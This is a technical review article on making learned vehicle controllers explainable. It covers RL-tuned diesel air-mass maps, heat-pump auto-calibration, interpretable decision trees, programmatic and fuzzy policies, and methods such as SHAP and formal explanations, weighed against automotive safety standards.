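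If the network returned −18 at that operating point, the setpoint would be 493 with the network in place, so the map would differ from the learned value by 3.8 milligrams. Such errors arise between grid points, where the map interpolates. Kampmeier and colleagues expect a slight loss of performance from every transfer and accept it in return for a controller they can explain.

Some control functions, such as PID controllers, are not maps. A PID controller multiplies the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change by three gains and adds the results. It has no grid points, so engineers would have to search for gains that come close to the behaviour of the old controller plus the network. The team proposes particle swarm optimisation for this search, in which many candidate sets of gains move through the range of possible values towards the best sets found so far. Three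 gains may not be enough to reproduce what the network does, and the team's experiment did not test this variant.

Because each correction is small, one pass may not be enough where the original map is far off. The engineers can then repeat the process, starting from the improved map.

### Seventeen days on a test rig

The team tried the process on the air-mass setpoint of a production diesel ECU, using a hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) rig with a simulated engine. A small separate computer ran the network and exchanged values with the ECU. The reward was

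r = −α₁·(NOx flow) − α₂·(soot flow) − α₃·|boost-pressure error|,

where α₁ to α₃ are the reward weights. The team left out a penalty for stalling because small corrections were unlikely to stall the engine.

Training began with a poor map that recirculated very little exhaust gas. The simulated car drove a 430.9-second section of the WLTC, the official test cycle for new cars in Europe, at an average of 37.6 km/h. The team calibrated the map five times in succession, which took 2,463 training cycles. At one drive per cycle, this matches the 295 hours of engine running the team reports. The training computations took another 116 hours, bringing the total to 411 hours, or about 17 days.

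The average reward settled at about −840 in the first of the five iterations and rose to about −620 in the next two. It fluctuated in the last two, and the team stopped when the network began to explore more again instead of improving. Soot rose during training, but NOx fell from between 3.5 and 4 grams per drive to 1.05 grams, mainly because the engine recirculated more exhaust gas.

The network achieved the best score while it was still correcting the map. The table lists this score separately from the team's reported results for the exported map and for the production calibration, which is the carmaker's own map for this engine.

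| | Map with network | Exported map alone | Production calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | −570.6 | Not reported | −574.9 |
| NOx | 1.05 g | Lower than production | Highest of the three |
| Soot | 0.345 g | Slightly higher than production | Lowest of the three |

The network's reward is 4.3 points, or 0.75 per cent, higher than the production calibration's. Even a small loss in exporting the map could cancel that lead, so the published figures don't show whether the exported map earns a higher reward than the production map. When the team drove the car with the exported map on its own, it followed the speed curve, and torque, boost pressure and fuel use were close to those with the production calibration. Kampmeier and colleagues conclude that their calibration can compete with the production one but is not necessarily better.

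That is still a good result for a process that started from a poor map and had no access to the production values. It is weaker evidence that the process saves time. The team says it is much faster than manual calibration and needs almost no human intervention, but gives no figure for calibrating the same map by hand. Seventeen days of unattended running may well cost less than a few days of an engineer's work, but an engine has many maps, and a HiL rig can't run faster than real time.

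The production calibration also had to meet more requirements than the network. It has to work at full load, in the cold and at altitude, and its engineers presumably had to consider noise and wear. The network only had to do well on three quantities during a drive with mostly low and medium loads.

### What an engineer can explain afterwards

The exported map is as readable as any other. The ECU runs no neural network, so there are no network weights to inspect under ISO 26262, and the manufacturer can describe the map to an approval authority in the usual way.

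The map also shows parts of what the network learned. When the driver lifts off the pedal and the engine needs little or no fuel, the new calibration sets a much lower air mass than the production one, which reduces NOx. During acceleration it tends to set slightly more air. Since the map has only two inputs, the lower air mass must appear as a region of low values at small fuel quantities. A reviewer can find that region and ask whether it makes sense outside the test cycle.

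The map does not show why an entry is 460 rather than 480. To explain this, an engineer would need the reward weights, the engine model and a record of the drives. The weights matter most because they determine how the network trades one pollutant against another. In Picerno and colleagues' study of the EGR valve, the penalty in simulation was 1.42 points per gram of soot and 0.14 per gram of NOx. Emitting an extra 0.1 grams of soot therefore increases the reward whenever it saves more than about 1 gram of NOx, all else being equal. An engineer can state this reason in one sentence and defend or change it.

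On the rig, the network that Picerno and colleagues had trained in simulation produced 23 per cent less NOx than the production controller but 30 per cent more soot. Further training did not restore the balance, so they tried five NOx weights on the rig and continued with the best one. Kampmeier and colleagues also set their weights by hand but do not publish the values. They attribute their extra soot to the reward, in which the gains in NOx and boost pressure outweighed the penalty for soot. In a real project, somebody would have to decide whether that trade-off was acceptable, and documenting the weights with the map would make the decision easier to review.

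Conventional calibration has a similar weakness. Engineers often tune maps on an engine model too, and a value may reflect a compromise that nobody wrote down. A learned map with documented weights, model and drives could be easier to explain than an old map whose author has left the company.

The readability depends on giving the network only the map's inputs. Picerno and colleagues' network had 13 inputs, including how fast the driver was moving the pedal, and one version reduced NOx by 2.5 per cent and soot by 5.9 per cent compared with the production ECU. Kampmeier and colleagues' correction reduced NOx but increased soot. The two networks controlled different functions, so the extra inputs may not explain the difference. But a map of speed and fuel quantity cannot store a response to pedal movement, so any benefit from that response is lost.

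### Local optima and unvisited operating points

Small corrections can trap the search at a local optimum, a setting that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Suppose an entry of 500 milligrams carries a penalty of 100 points, 480 carries 104 and 430 only 90. A network that may change the entry by at most 20 milligrams will stay at 500 because 480 is worse. Repeating the process does not help, since the next pass starts from 500 again. Kampmeier and colleagues suspect that a local optimum caused the unstable rewards in their last two iterations. They suggest varying the size of the permitted correction, but larger corrections make exploration riskier.

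The limit on each correction keeps each training run close to the map it started from, but the finished map can still end up far from the original. Over four iterations, the setpoints at part load fell to 60 per cent of their initial values, a drop that four successive cuts of 12 per cent would produce. Engineers therefore have to validate the finished map as a new calibration.

Another problem is that the experiment used seven minutes of mostly gentle driving, although the process calls for driving cycles that reach every operating point. The network changed the frequently visited parts of the map a lot and left the rest almost unchanged. This is better than arbitrary changes, but the full-load part of the map still has roughly the poor values it started with. The method also does not guarantee that rarely visited parts will stay almost unchanged, since training a network at some operating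 points can change its output at others. An engineer could count the visits to each grid point and discard corrections where there were too few.

The team did not test the exported map in a car or on a real engine. The NOx and soot figures come from models, so an error in those models would have affected both the training and the evaluation. The models in Picerno and colleagues' earlier rig could not simulate ageing components, noise or vibration. Kampmeier and colleagues use the words "production-ready" in their title but conclude only that the map could perhaps go into a prototype vehicle.

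Related work has gone further towards real hardware. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control* (Bedei, Koch et al., 2025) used RL to control the load of a single-cylinder engine on a test bench. *Methodology for Real-World Automated Function Development* (Badalian, Picerno et al., 2025) describes how to move training from simulation to a HiL rig and then into a vehicle. Testing the exported map in a vehicle therefore looks feasible. It would be simpler than training in the car because an ordinary map needs no extra computer.

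### A heat pump tuned in the car

Garg, Silvas and Willems, who wrote the 2021 survey of learned engine control, have since tuned a map setting on a real vehicle. Their *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system* (2026) concerns the heat pump that cools an electric car's cabin. All three work at Eindhoven University of Technology, and two also work at the Dutch research organisation TNO. The parts supplier DENSO funded the study.

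The setting is the subcooling, which is how far the liquid refrigerant cools below the temperature at which it condenses. More subcooling lets each kilogram of refrigerant absorb more heat from the cabin air, but the compressor has to do more work, so efficiency peaks at an intermediate value. The conventional controller uses a map that gives the target subcooling for each combination of outside temperature and humidity.

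This is a simpler problem than driving an engine through a test cycle because the conditions are steady and one choice does not affect the next. The program only has to find the best value for each set of conditions. It uses Gaussian process regression rather than a neural network. This method fits a curve through the measured efficiencies and estimates how uncertain the curve is at every untested value. A separate rule shortens the steps as the refrigerant pressure approaches its limit.

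In the first test, at 35 °C, the program started from a safe value of 15 degrees, then tried 12, 18 and 10.9. The new curve then indicated a possible optimum at 3 degrees, with great uncertainty, but a measurement there ruled it out. After seven trials the program settled on 14.8 degrees. Garg and colleagues had separately measured the whole range and found the true optimum at 14.4.

| Conditions | Map: efficiency relative to the optimum | Learned setting: efficiency relative to the optimum |
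|---|---|---|
| 35 °C, 10% humidity | −2% | +0.4% |
| The same, with a higher pressure limit | −2% | −2% |
| 40 °C, 30% humidity | −0.44% | −1.3% |

The optimum comes from a curve fitted to measurements, which is probably why one setting scores slightly above it. The researchers conclude that their method outperforms the map, but it was more efficient in only one test, equal in another and less efficient in the third. Its main advantage is that calibration takes less time, by their calculation 69 per cent less over the whole development cycle, mostly because engineers no longer have to build a detailed model of the heat pump and tune the map on it first.

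This figure is an estimate for a complete project, but the experiment covered one map and two sets of outside conditions. A map with ten temperatures and five humidities would need 50 such searches of seven or eight trials each, and the climatic chamber would have to change conditions between searches. A machine-learning specialist also has to set up the search, which offsets some of the saved effort.

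The values chosen by the heat-pump method are easier to explain than those from the diesel experiment. Each one comes from a curve through seven or eight measurements on the actual car, and an engineer can see from the curve why 14.8 degrees was better than 10.9. This is possible because the program chooses one number at a time under steady conditions. In the diesel experiment, an air-mass setpoint affects emissions over many seconds of changing load, so no single curve can justify one entry in the setpoint map.

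Garg and colleagues also want to study learning on the road. If the settings kept changing in customers' cars, engineers could still read the current values, but they could no longer review them all before sale.

### Tuning without reinforcement learning

Engineers can automate calibration without RL. Extremum seeking, for example, varies a setting slightly and regularly, measures whether the result improves, and shifts the setting in the better direction. Versmissen, Vlaswinkel and Willems (2026), in *Experimental demonstration of safe and automated in-cylinder pressure shaping*, used it on a truck engine with one working cylinder that burned diesel and petrol together. The program adjusted the proportion of petrol and the timing of the diesel injection to bring the cylinder pressure closer to that of an ideal engine cycle. It converged close to the most efficient point within four minutes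 and could also keep peak pressure within a limit.

Extremum seeking, a much simpler method than RL, can work on a real engine at a single steady operating point. But it can get stuck at a local optimum, which is why Garg and colleagues chose a method that looks for other peaks. Extremum seeking also optimises one operating point at a time, so it does not learn how a setting affects emissions several seconds later.

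Meli and colleagues address a different task, in which engineers already know what the software should output and need tables that produce it. Their example is the part of an ECU that estimates oil temperature using three one-input tables and one two-input table. Their program describes each table as a smooth curve or surface with a few parameters, and adjusts the parameters of all four tables together to match the output to a recorded drive. The best of 12 attempts had a typical error of 1.9 °C, and all 12 took about 60 hours of computing in total.

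Missing data caused the same trouble as in the diesel experiment. The test car's engine never ran below 1,000 revolutions per minute, and the program failed to recover a steep section of one table between 680 and 1,000.

The same study shows that a table can fit the data and still make little physical sense. With only loose limits on the parameters, the output followed the recording fairly closely, but two of the tables lost their characteristic shape. Errors in one table had compensated for errors in another. Meli and colleagues therefore took tighter limits from a database of earlier production calibrations. When they later relaxed these limits, the fit improved slightly but one table lost its shape again, so they kept the tighter ones.

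## Can a readable controller be learned directly?

An automatically tuned map is readable because engineers fix its form beforehand, but a two-input map does not suit every task. Learning can also search for the controller's form, provided it considers only forms that people can read. The controller trained on the reward is then already readable and, unlike in distillation, does not have to be translated afterwards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 54 works that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that imitate an opaque one. Twenty of the 54 split a task into subtasks, an approach researchers first developed to improve performance. The forms most relevant to vehicles are decision trees with small formulas at the leaves, short formulas or programs, and fuzzy rules.

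### Trees with formulas at the leaves

A plain decision tree gives one fixed command per leaf, so it needs many leaves to approximate a smooth response. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) introduced Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs), whose leaves hold linear formulas instead. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe ICCTs in full in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*. Four of these researchers worked at Ford, which helped to fund the research.

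Gradient training, with its many small changes, fails with an ordinary yes-or-no question, because moving a threshold from 40 to 41 metres does nothing for a car that is 60 metres behind the next one. The usual remedy is a soft split, which sends the input down both branches in proportions that change gradually:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b))).

Here y is the share of the "yes" branch, x the inputs, w their weights, b a threshold and α the steepness. A tree of soft splits is hard to read because every split involves all the inputs and every leaf contributes to the command.

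Earlier methods trained the soft tree and hardened it at the end, which could make it perform much worse. In a lane-keeping task, one such tree scored 464.7 before hardening and −43,526 after it. An ICCT hardens its splits at every training step, keeping only the input with the largest weight and following only the likelier branch. The training program updates the weights using the gradient of the soft version. In an example from Paleja and colleagues, the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights are 2 and 1, and b and α are both 1. The split keeps the first input, and 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 gives y = 0.95, so the tree takes the "yes" branch. The finished rule checks whether the first input is above 0.5.

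The leaves use the same trick to select their inputs. Engineers decide how many inputs a leaf may use, and training decides which ones.

### A distance controller with two leaves

An invented controller for keeping a distance shows what such a tree looks like. It commands an acceleration in m/s², with speeds in metres per second and the gap to the car ahead in metres:

- If the gap is above 40: 0.2 × (30 − own speed).
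- Otherwise: 0.05 × (gap − 30) + 0.4 × (speed of the car ahead − own speed).

The first leaf's target is a cruising speed of 30, and the second's is a gap of 30 metres. At a speed of 25 and a gap of 60 metres, the command is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, a gentle acceleration. At the same speed, but 25 metres behind a car travelling at 23, the command is 0.05 × (−5) + 0.4 × (−2) = −1.05, so the car brakes.

An engineer can check each leaf at the edges of its range. When the gap is 5 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, the second leaf brakes at 5.25 m/s². Avoiding a collision would take 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m/s², even if the car ahead keeps its speed. The controller therefore needs another leaf for emergencies, and the engineer can add one without changing the others.

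The boundary between the leaves is a weak point. Suppose the car is doing 25 and closing in on one doing 23. Just above 40 metres, the command is 1.0. At 40 metres, it is 0.05 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.3. The commanded acceleration changes by 1.3 m/s² within a few centimetres, and a noisy distance sensor could make it jump back and forth.

Engineers often prevent this with hysteresis, for instance by switching to the second leaf at 40 metres and back only at 45. *D4+* (2025) uses hysteresis for simulated cars that alternate between cruising and distance keeping, to avoid continuous switching. But the controller must then store its last choice, so a reader can no longer work out the command from the current measurements alone.

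### How well the trees drive

Paleja and colleagues compared ICCTs with networks of three sizes on six simulated tasks. The tasks were balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft, keeping a car in its lane, and three in which one car had to smooth the flow of traffic. The table compares trees with two inputs per leaf with the best of the three networks.

| Task | Tree's reward | Numbers in tree | Best network's reward | Numbers in network |
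|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 29 | 1,000 | 79 |
| Lunar landing | 258.4 | 101 | 298.5 | 68,610 |
| Lane keeping | 458.5 | 125 | 478.2 | 69,377 |
| Single-lane ring road | 121.9 | 125 | 121.8 | 151 |
| Multi-lane ring road | 1,280.4 | 205 | 1,239.5 | 3,266 |
| Figure-of-eight road | 1,088.6 | 125 | 1,104.3 | 73,473 |

The trees performed about as well as the networks on most tasks but clearly worse on the lunar landing. The paper reports an advantage for the trees of up to 33 per cent, from the multi-lane ring road. That figure matches a comparison with the average of the three networks, one of which did very badly. The trees' advantage over the best network is 3.3 per cent.

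Direct learning did not always beat distillation either. ICCTs with fixed commands at the leaves scored higher than trees distilled with DAgger on three tasks and lower on the other three.

In a simulation of the I-94 motorway in Michigan, the policy had 19 inputs and controlled acceleration and steering. A tree with four leaves and 49 parameters earned a reward of 911 over ten drives, with no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes. A network with 862 parameters was equally safe and earned 901. The largest network had one collision. The other four trees were also readable, but they made between 7 and 30 unsafe lane changes.

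The researchers also asked 34 people to calculate outputs by hand from a tree, from the same tree written as a paragraph, and from a network. On the motorway task, people were more accurate with the tree than with the network, and much faster with either form of the tree. They also rated both forms as more interpretable. This confirms that people can follow a small tree, but the study did not test whether they can find a fault in one.

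Later work has found other ways to train trees directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) trains hard trees with standard RL algorithms, including PPO. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) uses no gradients. Its program represents each tree as a list of numbers, tries many variations and keeps the better ones. After pruning, its home-energy trees have at most four questions.

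### Formulas and programs

A program can express things that are awkward in a tree, such as the sum of past errors. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) describes a small language for a racing simulator, in which a program can be a single PID controller or switch between several. One program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. A trained network still guides the search for a program, but is not part of the result. The search tries many program structures, tunes their numbers to imitate the network, and then improves the best program using the reward as well.

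Language models can now propose the structures instead. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, have a language model write short programs while a separate optimiser tunes the numbers in them. The tuning raised the reward on all five of their simulated tasks, for a four-legged robot from 62 to 181. Their program for swinging up a pendulum has one condition. When the pendulum is more than about 28 degrees from upright, the motor pushes in the direction of movement, which adds energy. Closer to upright, the command is

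9.437 × sin(angle) − 2.746 × (rate of change of the angle),

which an engineer will recognise as a form of PD control, a PID controller without the accumulated error.

Their other programs are harder to trust. One for catching a ball in a cup acts only if a distance is greater than −12.071, which is always true. In the program for a running robot, the name "vel" suggests velocity, but the variable contains the fourth to sixth inputs, which are positions according to the program's header. The robot runs well, at 2.5 metres per second, but an engineer who relied on the names would explain the controller wrongly. Anyone reviewing such a program has to check every name against the signal list.

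In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve a 59-line program for the lunar landing. The program landed successfully in 70 per cent of tests, against 60 per cent for a network trained with PPO, but its average reward was 67 per cent of the network's. They scored each candidate on ten landings, so if the success rates also come from ten landings, the program succeeded only once more than the network.

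Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits recorded data. *NOVA* (2026) tested more than 10,000 algebraic structures on 4.7 million observations of human drivers following another car. The best formula had a typical error of 1.4 m/s², and on urban roads it explained only about 2 per cent of the variation. The formula also describes how people drive, which a carmaker may not want to copy.

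### Fuzzy rules

A fuzzy controller consists of rules such as "if the gap is short and the car is closing in fast, brake hard". A membership function states how well a measurement fits a word, from 0 to 1. In a Takagi-Sugeno controller, each rule has its own formula, and the command is their average, weighted by how well each rule's conditions fit:

u = Σ wᵢ·fᵢ(x) / Σ wᵢ.

The two leaves of the distance controller can serve as such rules. The membership of "short gap" could fall linearly from 1 at 35 metres to 0 at 45, with the membership of "long gap" equal to 1 minus that value. At 40 metres each rule would have a weight of 0.5, so the command in the boundary example would be 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 0.35. This removes the jump, but between 35 and 45 metres the reader has to consider both formulas.

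*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) includes a hand-written fuzzy controller for an underwater vehicle. The controller uses five words to describe the error and five to describe its rate of change, which gives 25 rules, each with a fixed output. If the memberships of neighbouring words always add up to 1, such a controller is mathematically identical to a 5 by 5 map with interpolation. Calibration engineers could therefore review it as they review a map.

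Learning can adjust both the conditions and the formulas in a rule. If the conditions stay fixed, ordinary least squares can fit the formulas to example data. *Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry* (2026) did this for a drone that turns to follow a target. The fitted rules came closer to the correct angle than the hand-written ones, but the hand-written rules were slightly more consistent in choosing the correct side.

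*Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (Ishihara, 2026) describes a controller that can learn both its membership functions and its rule weights through reinforcement learning. The new method estimates the reward from expert demonstrations, so engineers do not have to design one. It learned to control a vehicle's speed with far less training than a conventional method needed, but only in simulation.

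Training can also damage readability. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2026) lists what readers need, including words with distinguishable meanings and a small number of rules. If training moves "short" and "medium" until they cover nearly the same distances, the rules still look like sentences, but the two words mean almost the same thing. An engineer can check for this overlap by plotting the membership functions.

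### Does readability cost performance?

The lunar landing task shows most clearly how sparse leaves lower the score. An eight-leaf ICCT earned 190 points with one input per leaf, 258 with two, 276 with three and 300 with all eight. Only the tree with all eight inputs, whose leaves were no longer sparse, matched the best network, and it scored slightly higher. A score of 200 counts as a successful landing, so an engineer might well prefer two inputs per leaf.

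Making a controller readable need not reduce its performance much when the inputs are few and physically meaningful. Control engineers have long used linear formulas within limited operating ranges, and a tree can divide the full range into smaller ones where such formulas work. Leaving out inputs can even improve performance. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that networks typically use every available input and can pick up accidental correlations, and some of their networks performed better on new problems when given fewer inputs.

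Their racing results are less favourable to readable controllers. On the two training tracks, the programs took 61 and 158 seconds per lap, against 54 and 109 for the networks. The programs also completed four unfamiliar tracks on which the networks crashed, but Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that this was because the programs drove more slowly, not because they were readable. They halved the reward for speed and retrained the networks. Fewer than half of the networks then learned to complete their training track, but most of those that did also completed the unfamiliar tracks.

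A complete table of fuzzy rules, like a map, multiplies in size with each added input. A tree can ignore most inputs, but only if the task allows it. Raw camera images are harder to handle because the brightness of a single pixel means nothing to a driver or an engineer. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) has a vision-language model extract meaningful features first, then trains an ICCT-like tree on them. People can read the resulting tree, but not how the vision-language model produced the features.

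A readable controller may also perform poorly because the search missed a better one. According to *dtControl2+ε* (2026), an existing method for finding the best possible tree of a given size does not work beyond a depth of 3. For larger trees, researchers often cannot tell whether a better readable controller exists. The small gear-shift table, for instance, lost most of its network's fuel saving with only three inputs. But it was a distilled copy with fixed commands, and a directly trained tree might have done better.

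The most realistic recent test is Oksanen's *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), in which two language models directly wrote the 253 weights of a steering network. Starting from zero weights and using up to 25 simulated evaluations, both models produced a working controller. Most weights were unnecessary, and the structure resembled a readable classical design in which one control loop sets the target for another. The controllers steered a real tractor with errors of the same order as those of a standard geometric steering rule. Gradient training was more accurate but needed far more simulation.

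A large loss therefore seems avoidable for engines and gearboxes, whose signals mostly have a clear physical meaning, as long as a few inputs are enough. Nobody has shown this on a production vehicle, and the comparisons above come mainly from simulated driving and standard test problems.

### Why a short formula can still surprise

Suppose an engineer simplifies the distance controller to a single term:

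acceleration = 0.05 × (gap − 30).

Anyone can read this rule, because the car simply speeds up when the gap is too long and brakes when it is too short. But a car that starts 40 metres behind another at the same speed accelerates until the gap is 30 metres, and by then it is 2.2 metres per second faster than the car ahead. It overshoots to 20 metres, falls back to 40 and repeats this every 28 seconds. With a delay of half a second between measurement and acceleration, each swing is about 40 per cent larger than the one before, and the car hits the one ahead on its fourth approach. The longer formula avoids this because its speed term makes the car start braking before the gap is too short.

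The formula gives the command for one moment, but each command changes the next measurement. That change depends on the vehicle's mass, delays and actuators, none of which appear in the formula. Oksanen's original steering network was trained with a dead time of 0.2 seconds. The research tractor's steering had a dead time of 0.45 seconds and responded more slowly after that, so the same weights needed repair for the new machine.

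Memory also makes a controller's behaviour harder to predict, even when its formula is short. *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming* (2024) found that formulas without memory could not match the best possible controller when measurements were noisy. Formulas with internal memory could correct for the noise, but their commands also depend on what happened earlier. Engineers have to analyse or simulate the controller and the vehicle together to predict how a car will behave.

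## What can after-the-fact explanations of a network prove?

If no readable controller performs well enough, engineers can leave the trained network in the ECU and explain its behaviour with a separate method. Puiutta and Veith, in a survey that Saulières summarises, distinguish local explanations, which cover one choice of action, from global ones, which describe a whole policy. A local explanation can help an engineer understand a bad command, but a safety argument also has to cover the commands that nobody has looked at.

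### Dividing a command among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. The best-known method is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. It borrows a formula from game theory that divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the inputs are the players and the network's output is the winnings. In a network with n inputs, the share of input i is

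φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The term v(S) is the network's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and all the others have baseline values, such as those of steady driving. The last bracket is the change in output when input i also switches from its baseline to its actual value. The factor in front weights each set so that the sum is the average of this change over all orders of switching the inputs.

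Two hypothetical braking controllers show what the shares leave out. Let x₁ be 1 if the gap to the car ahead is short, and let x₂ be 1 if that gap is closing fast. Each is 0 otherwise. A command of 1 means full braking.

| Short gap, x₁ | Closing in fast, x₂ | Command x₁ × x₂ | Command 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both inputs are 1 and both baselines are 0. In the product controller, switching x₁ from 0 to 1 before x₂ changes nothing, while switching it after x₂ raises the command from 0 to 1, so its average contribution is 0.5. In the sum controller, x₁ adds 0.5 in either order. The same holds for x₂, so SHAP gives identical explanations for the two controllers. Yet at (1, 0), where the gap is short and the closing speed is zero, the product controller does not brake and the sum controller brakes at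 half force. Running SHAP at (1, 0) would also distinguish them, but so would comparing the two commands there.

The shares also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a car already following closely, at (1, 0), the explanation attributes the product controller's whole command to the closing speed and none of it to the gap. This is also correct, but it is the answer to a different question, and a reader can't identify that question without knowing the baseline.

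SHAP results can also mislead because a vehicle's inputs depend on one another. SHAP programs often fill in the missing inputs with values from other recorded moments. In a fixed gear, engine speed rises in step with vehicle speed, so mixing two moments can produce a car that does 100 km/h in top gear with its engine idling. Training never covered such a state, and the network's output there can distort the shares. *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) reports that only some SHAP results for a learned robot controller matched intuition, and gives dependence between inputs as a possible reason for the mismatches. A follow-up, *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021), compares ordinary SHAP with a version that accounts for the causal links between inputs. To use that version, someone must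 already know those links.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021) applied SHAP to a network that controls a car's speed. They trained it with DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous commands, on a single-lane route with speed limits. Their plots show which inputs raised the command, lowered it or hardly affected it at each time step. They wanted to justify the network's behaviour without giving up established deep reinforcement-learning methods, and they conclude that the plots are suitable for interpreting its decisions. An engineer could use a plot to check whether the car slowed because of a speed limit. However, the plots cover only the recorded drive, and as with the two braking controllers, a correct plot for one moment doesn't show what the network would do in the next.

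### Counterfactuals and sufficient inputs

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. According to Saulières, researchers have used such explanations relatively little in RL. Counterfactuals can distinguish the two braking controllers. If a command of at least 0.5 counts as braking, the product controller at (1, 1) would stop braking if either input changed to 0, but the sum controller would stop braking only if both inputs changed to 0.

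An engineer could ask how cold the coolant would have had to be for Picerno and colleagues' valve network to recirculate less exhaust gas if everything else had stayed the same. The answer might reveal an emission strategy that nobody had programmed. But many changes may reduce recirculation, and finding one does not rule out the others.

Formal explanations reverse the question. They identify inputs that are enough to guarantee the action, whatever the other inputs are. If the network N chose action c for the input values v, a set of inputs E explains that choice when

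for every permitted x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, then N(x) = c.

For the product controller at (1, 1), E has to contain both inputs, while for the sum controller either one is enough. The "for every" makes this a mathematical guarantee, which SHAP does not provide. A program called a verifier checks the guarantee by searching all permitted inputs for a counterexample. To find a short explanation, the verifier starts with all inputs fixed and frees them one at a time, fixing an input again if freeing it would allow a different action. The resulting set is minimal, meaning no input in it can be dropped, but trying the inputs in another order may lead to a smaller set.

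### A guarantee over several time steps

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extended formal explanations to sequences of actions, in which each action affects the next state. Each explanation lists particular inputs at particular steps. For a run of k steps, it guarantees that the network chooses the same k actions in every sequence of states that has the same values for those inputs and obeys the rules for how one state can follow another.

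The transition rules can shorten an explanation. In one small example, they keep an input's value the same from the first step to the second, and that value is enough to determine the action at each step. Fixing the input at the first step therefore guarantees both actions, so the explanation doesn't need to fix it again at the second.

Checking all k steps together requires k linked copies of the network, and the time needed can grow exponentially. Bassan and colleagues avoid this by shortening the explanation one step at a time, in order, while everything later stays fixed. Each check then needs only one copy of the network. They tested this on a simulated agent that moves through a grid, with eight inputs per step. Finding a minimal explanation took about one second on average, against 304 seconds with linked copies, and the explanations were about half as long. A separate method for finding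 the smallest explanation took 39 seconds on average. In one eight-step run, five of the 64 input values were enough to force the whole path. They were some of the position readings at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step.

The study also tested popular explanation methods that do not use a verifier. These handled larger problems but often returned sets of inputs that did not guarantee the network's actions.

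The guarantee is strict but narrow. It applies when the listed inputs have exactly the recorded values, and a car's sensors rarely repeat a set of readings to the last digit. It covers only k steps and depends on the accuracy of the transition rules. It also doesn't show that an action is safe, since a verifier can produce an equally rigorous explanation for a dangerous one.

The longest runs in Bassan and colleagues' tests had 14 steps. For Laflamme and colleagues' gearbox network, which chooses a gear every half second, that would cover seven seconds of driving. Gear choice otherwise suits the method well because it involves few inputs and few possible actions. For a valve that can open to any position, engineers would first have to decide how far two commands may differ and still count as the same action. Bassan and colleagues leave larger systems to future work.

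### Comparing explanations with the evidence that standards require

Priyadershi and colleagues compared explanation methods by asking whether each produces the right kind of evidence for a safety case. They derived their 19 criteria from the AMLAS guidance, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262. The criteria cover seven stages of development and use: hazard identification (four criteria), safety requirements (two), data management (three), model development (one), verification (two), runtime monitoring (three) and incident investigation (four).

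The team scored six methods against every criterion. A method got 2 points if its type of output satisfies the criterion, 1 if it partly satisfies it and 0 if it fails. A structural causal model consists of a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and equations for the effects. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that influenced a network. A reasoning trace is text in which a model gives a reason for its action.

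| Method | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactuals | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasoning trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

SHAP comes fourth, although it was the most frequent method in a review of 84 papers on explaining automated driving.

For each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues subtracted the best score among the four other methods from the best score among the two causal ones, then divided the difference by the maximum possible score. The four criteria for hazard identification are a directed chain from cause to harm, a measured size of effect, control for confounding factors, and a list of triggering conditions. The structural causal model scores all 8 points. Counterfactuals, the best of the other methods, score 3, so the gap is (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5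 per cent. The gap is 50 per cent for both data management and incident investigation. Causal methods have no advantage at the other four stages. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that the three stages with gaps of at least 30 per cent need causal methods.

The cold start at altitude shows why a ranked list does not satisfy the first of these criteria. Suppose the valve opens too far, the engine stalls, and SHAP ranks coolant temperature first, air pressure second and pedal position third. The causal chain in ISO/PAS 8800 would link the cold start to the stall through the lack of such starts in the training data. The list shows no causal links between its items, and it cannot include the lack of training data, because that is not an input to the network. SHAP does perform a kind of experiment on the network by changing its inputs, but it does not show how colder air would change all the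 inputs together, or how the resulting command would affect the engine.

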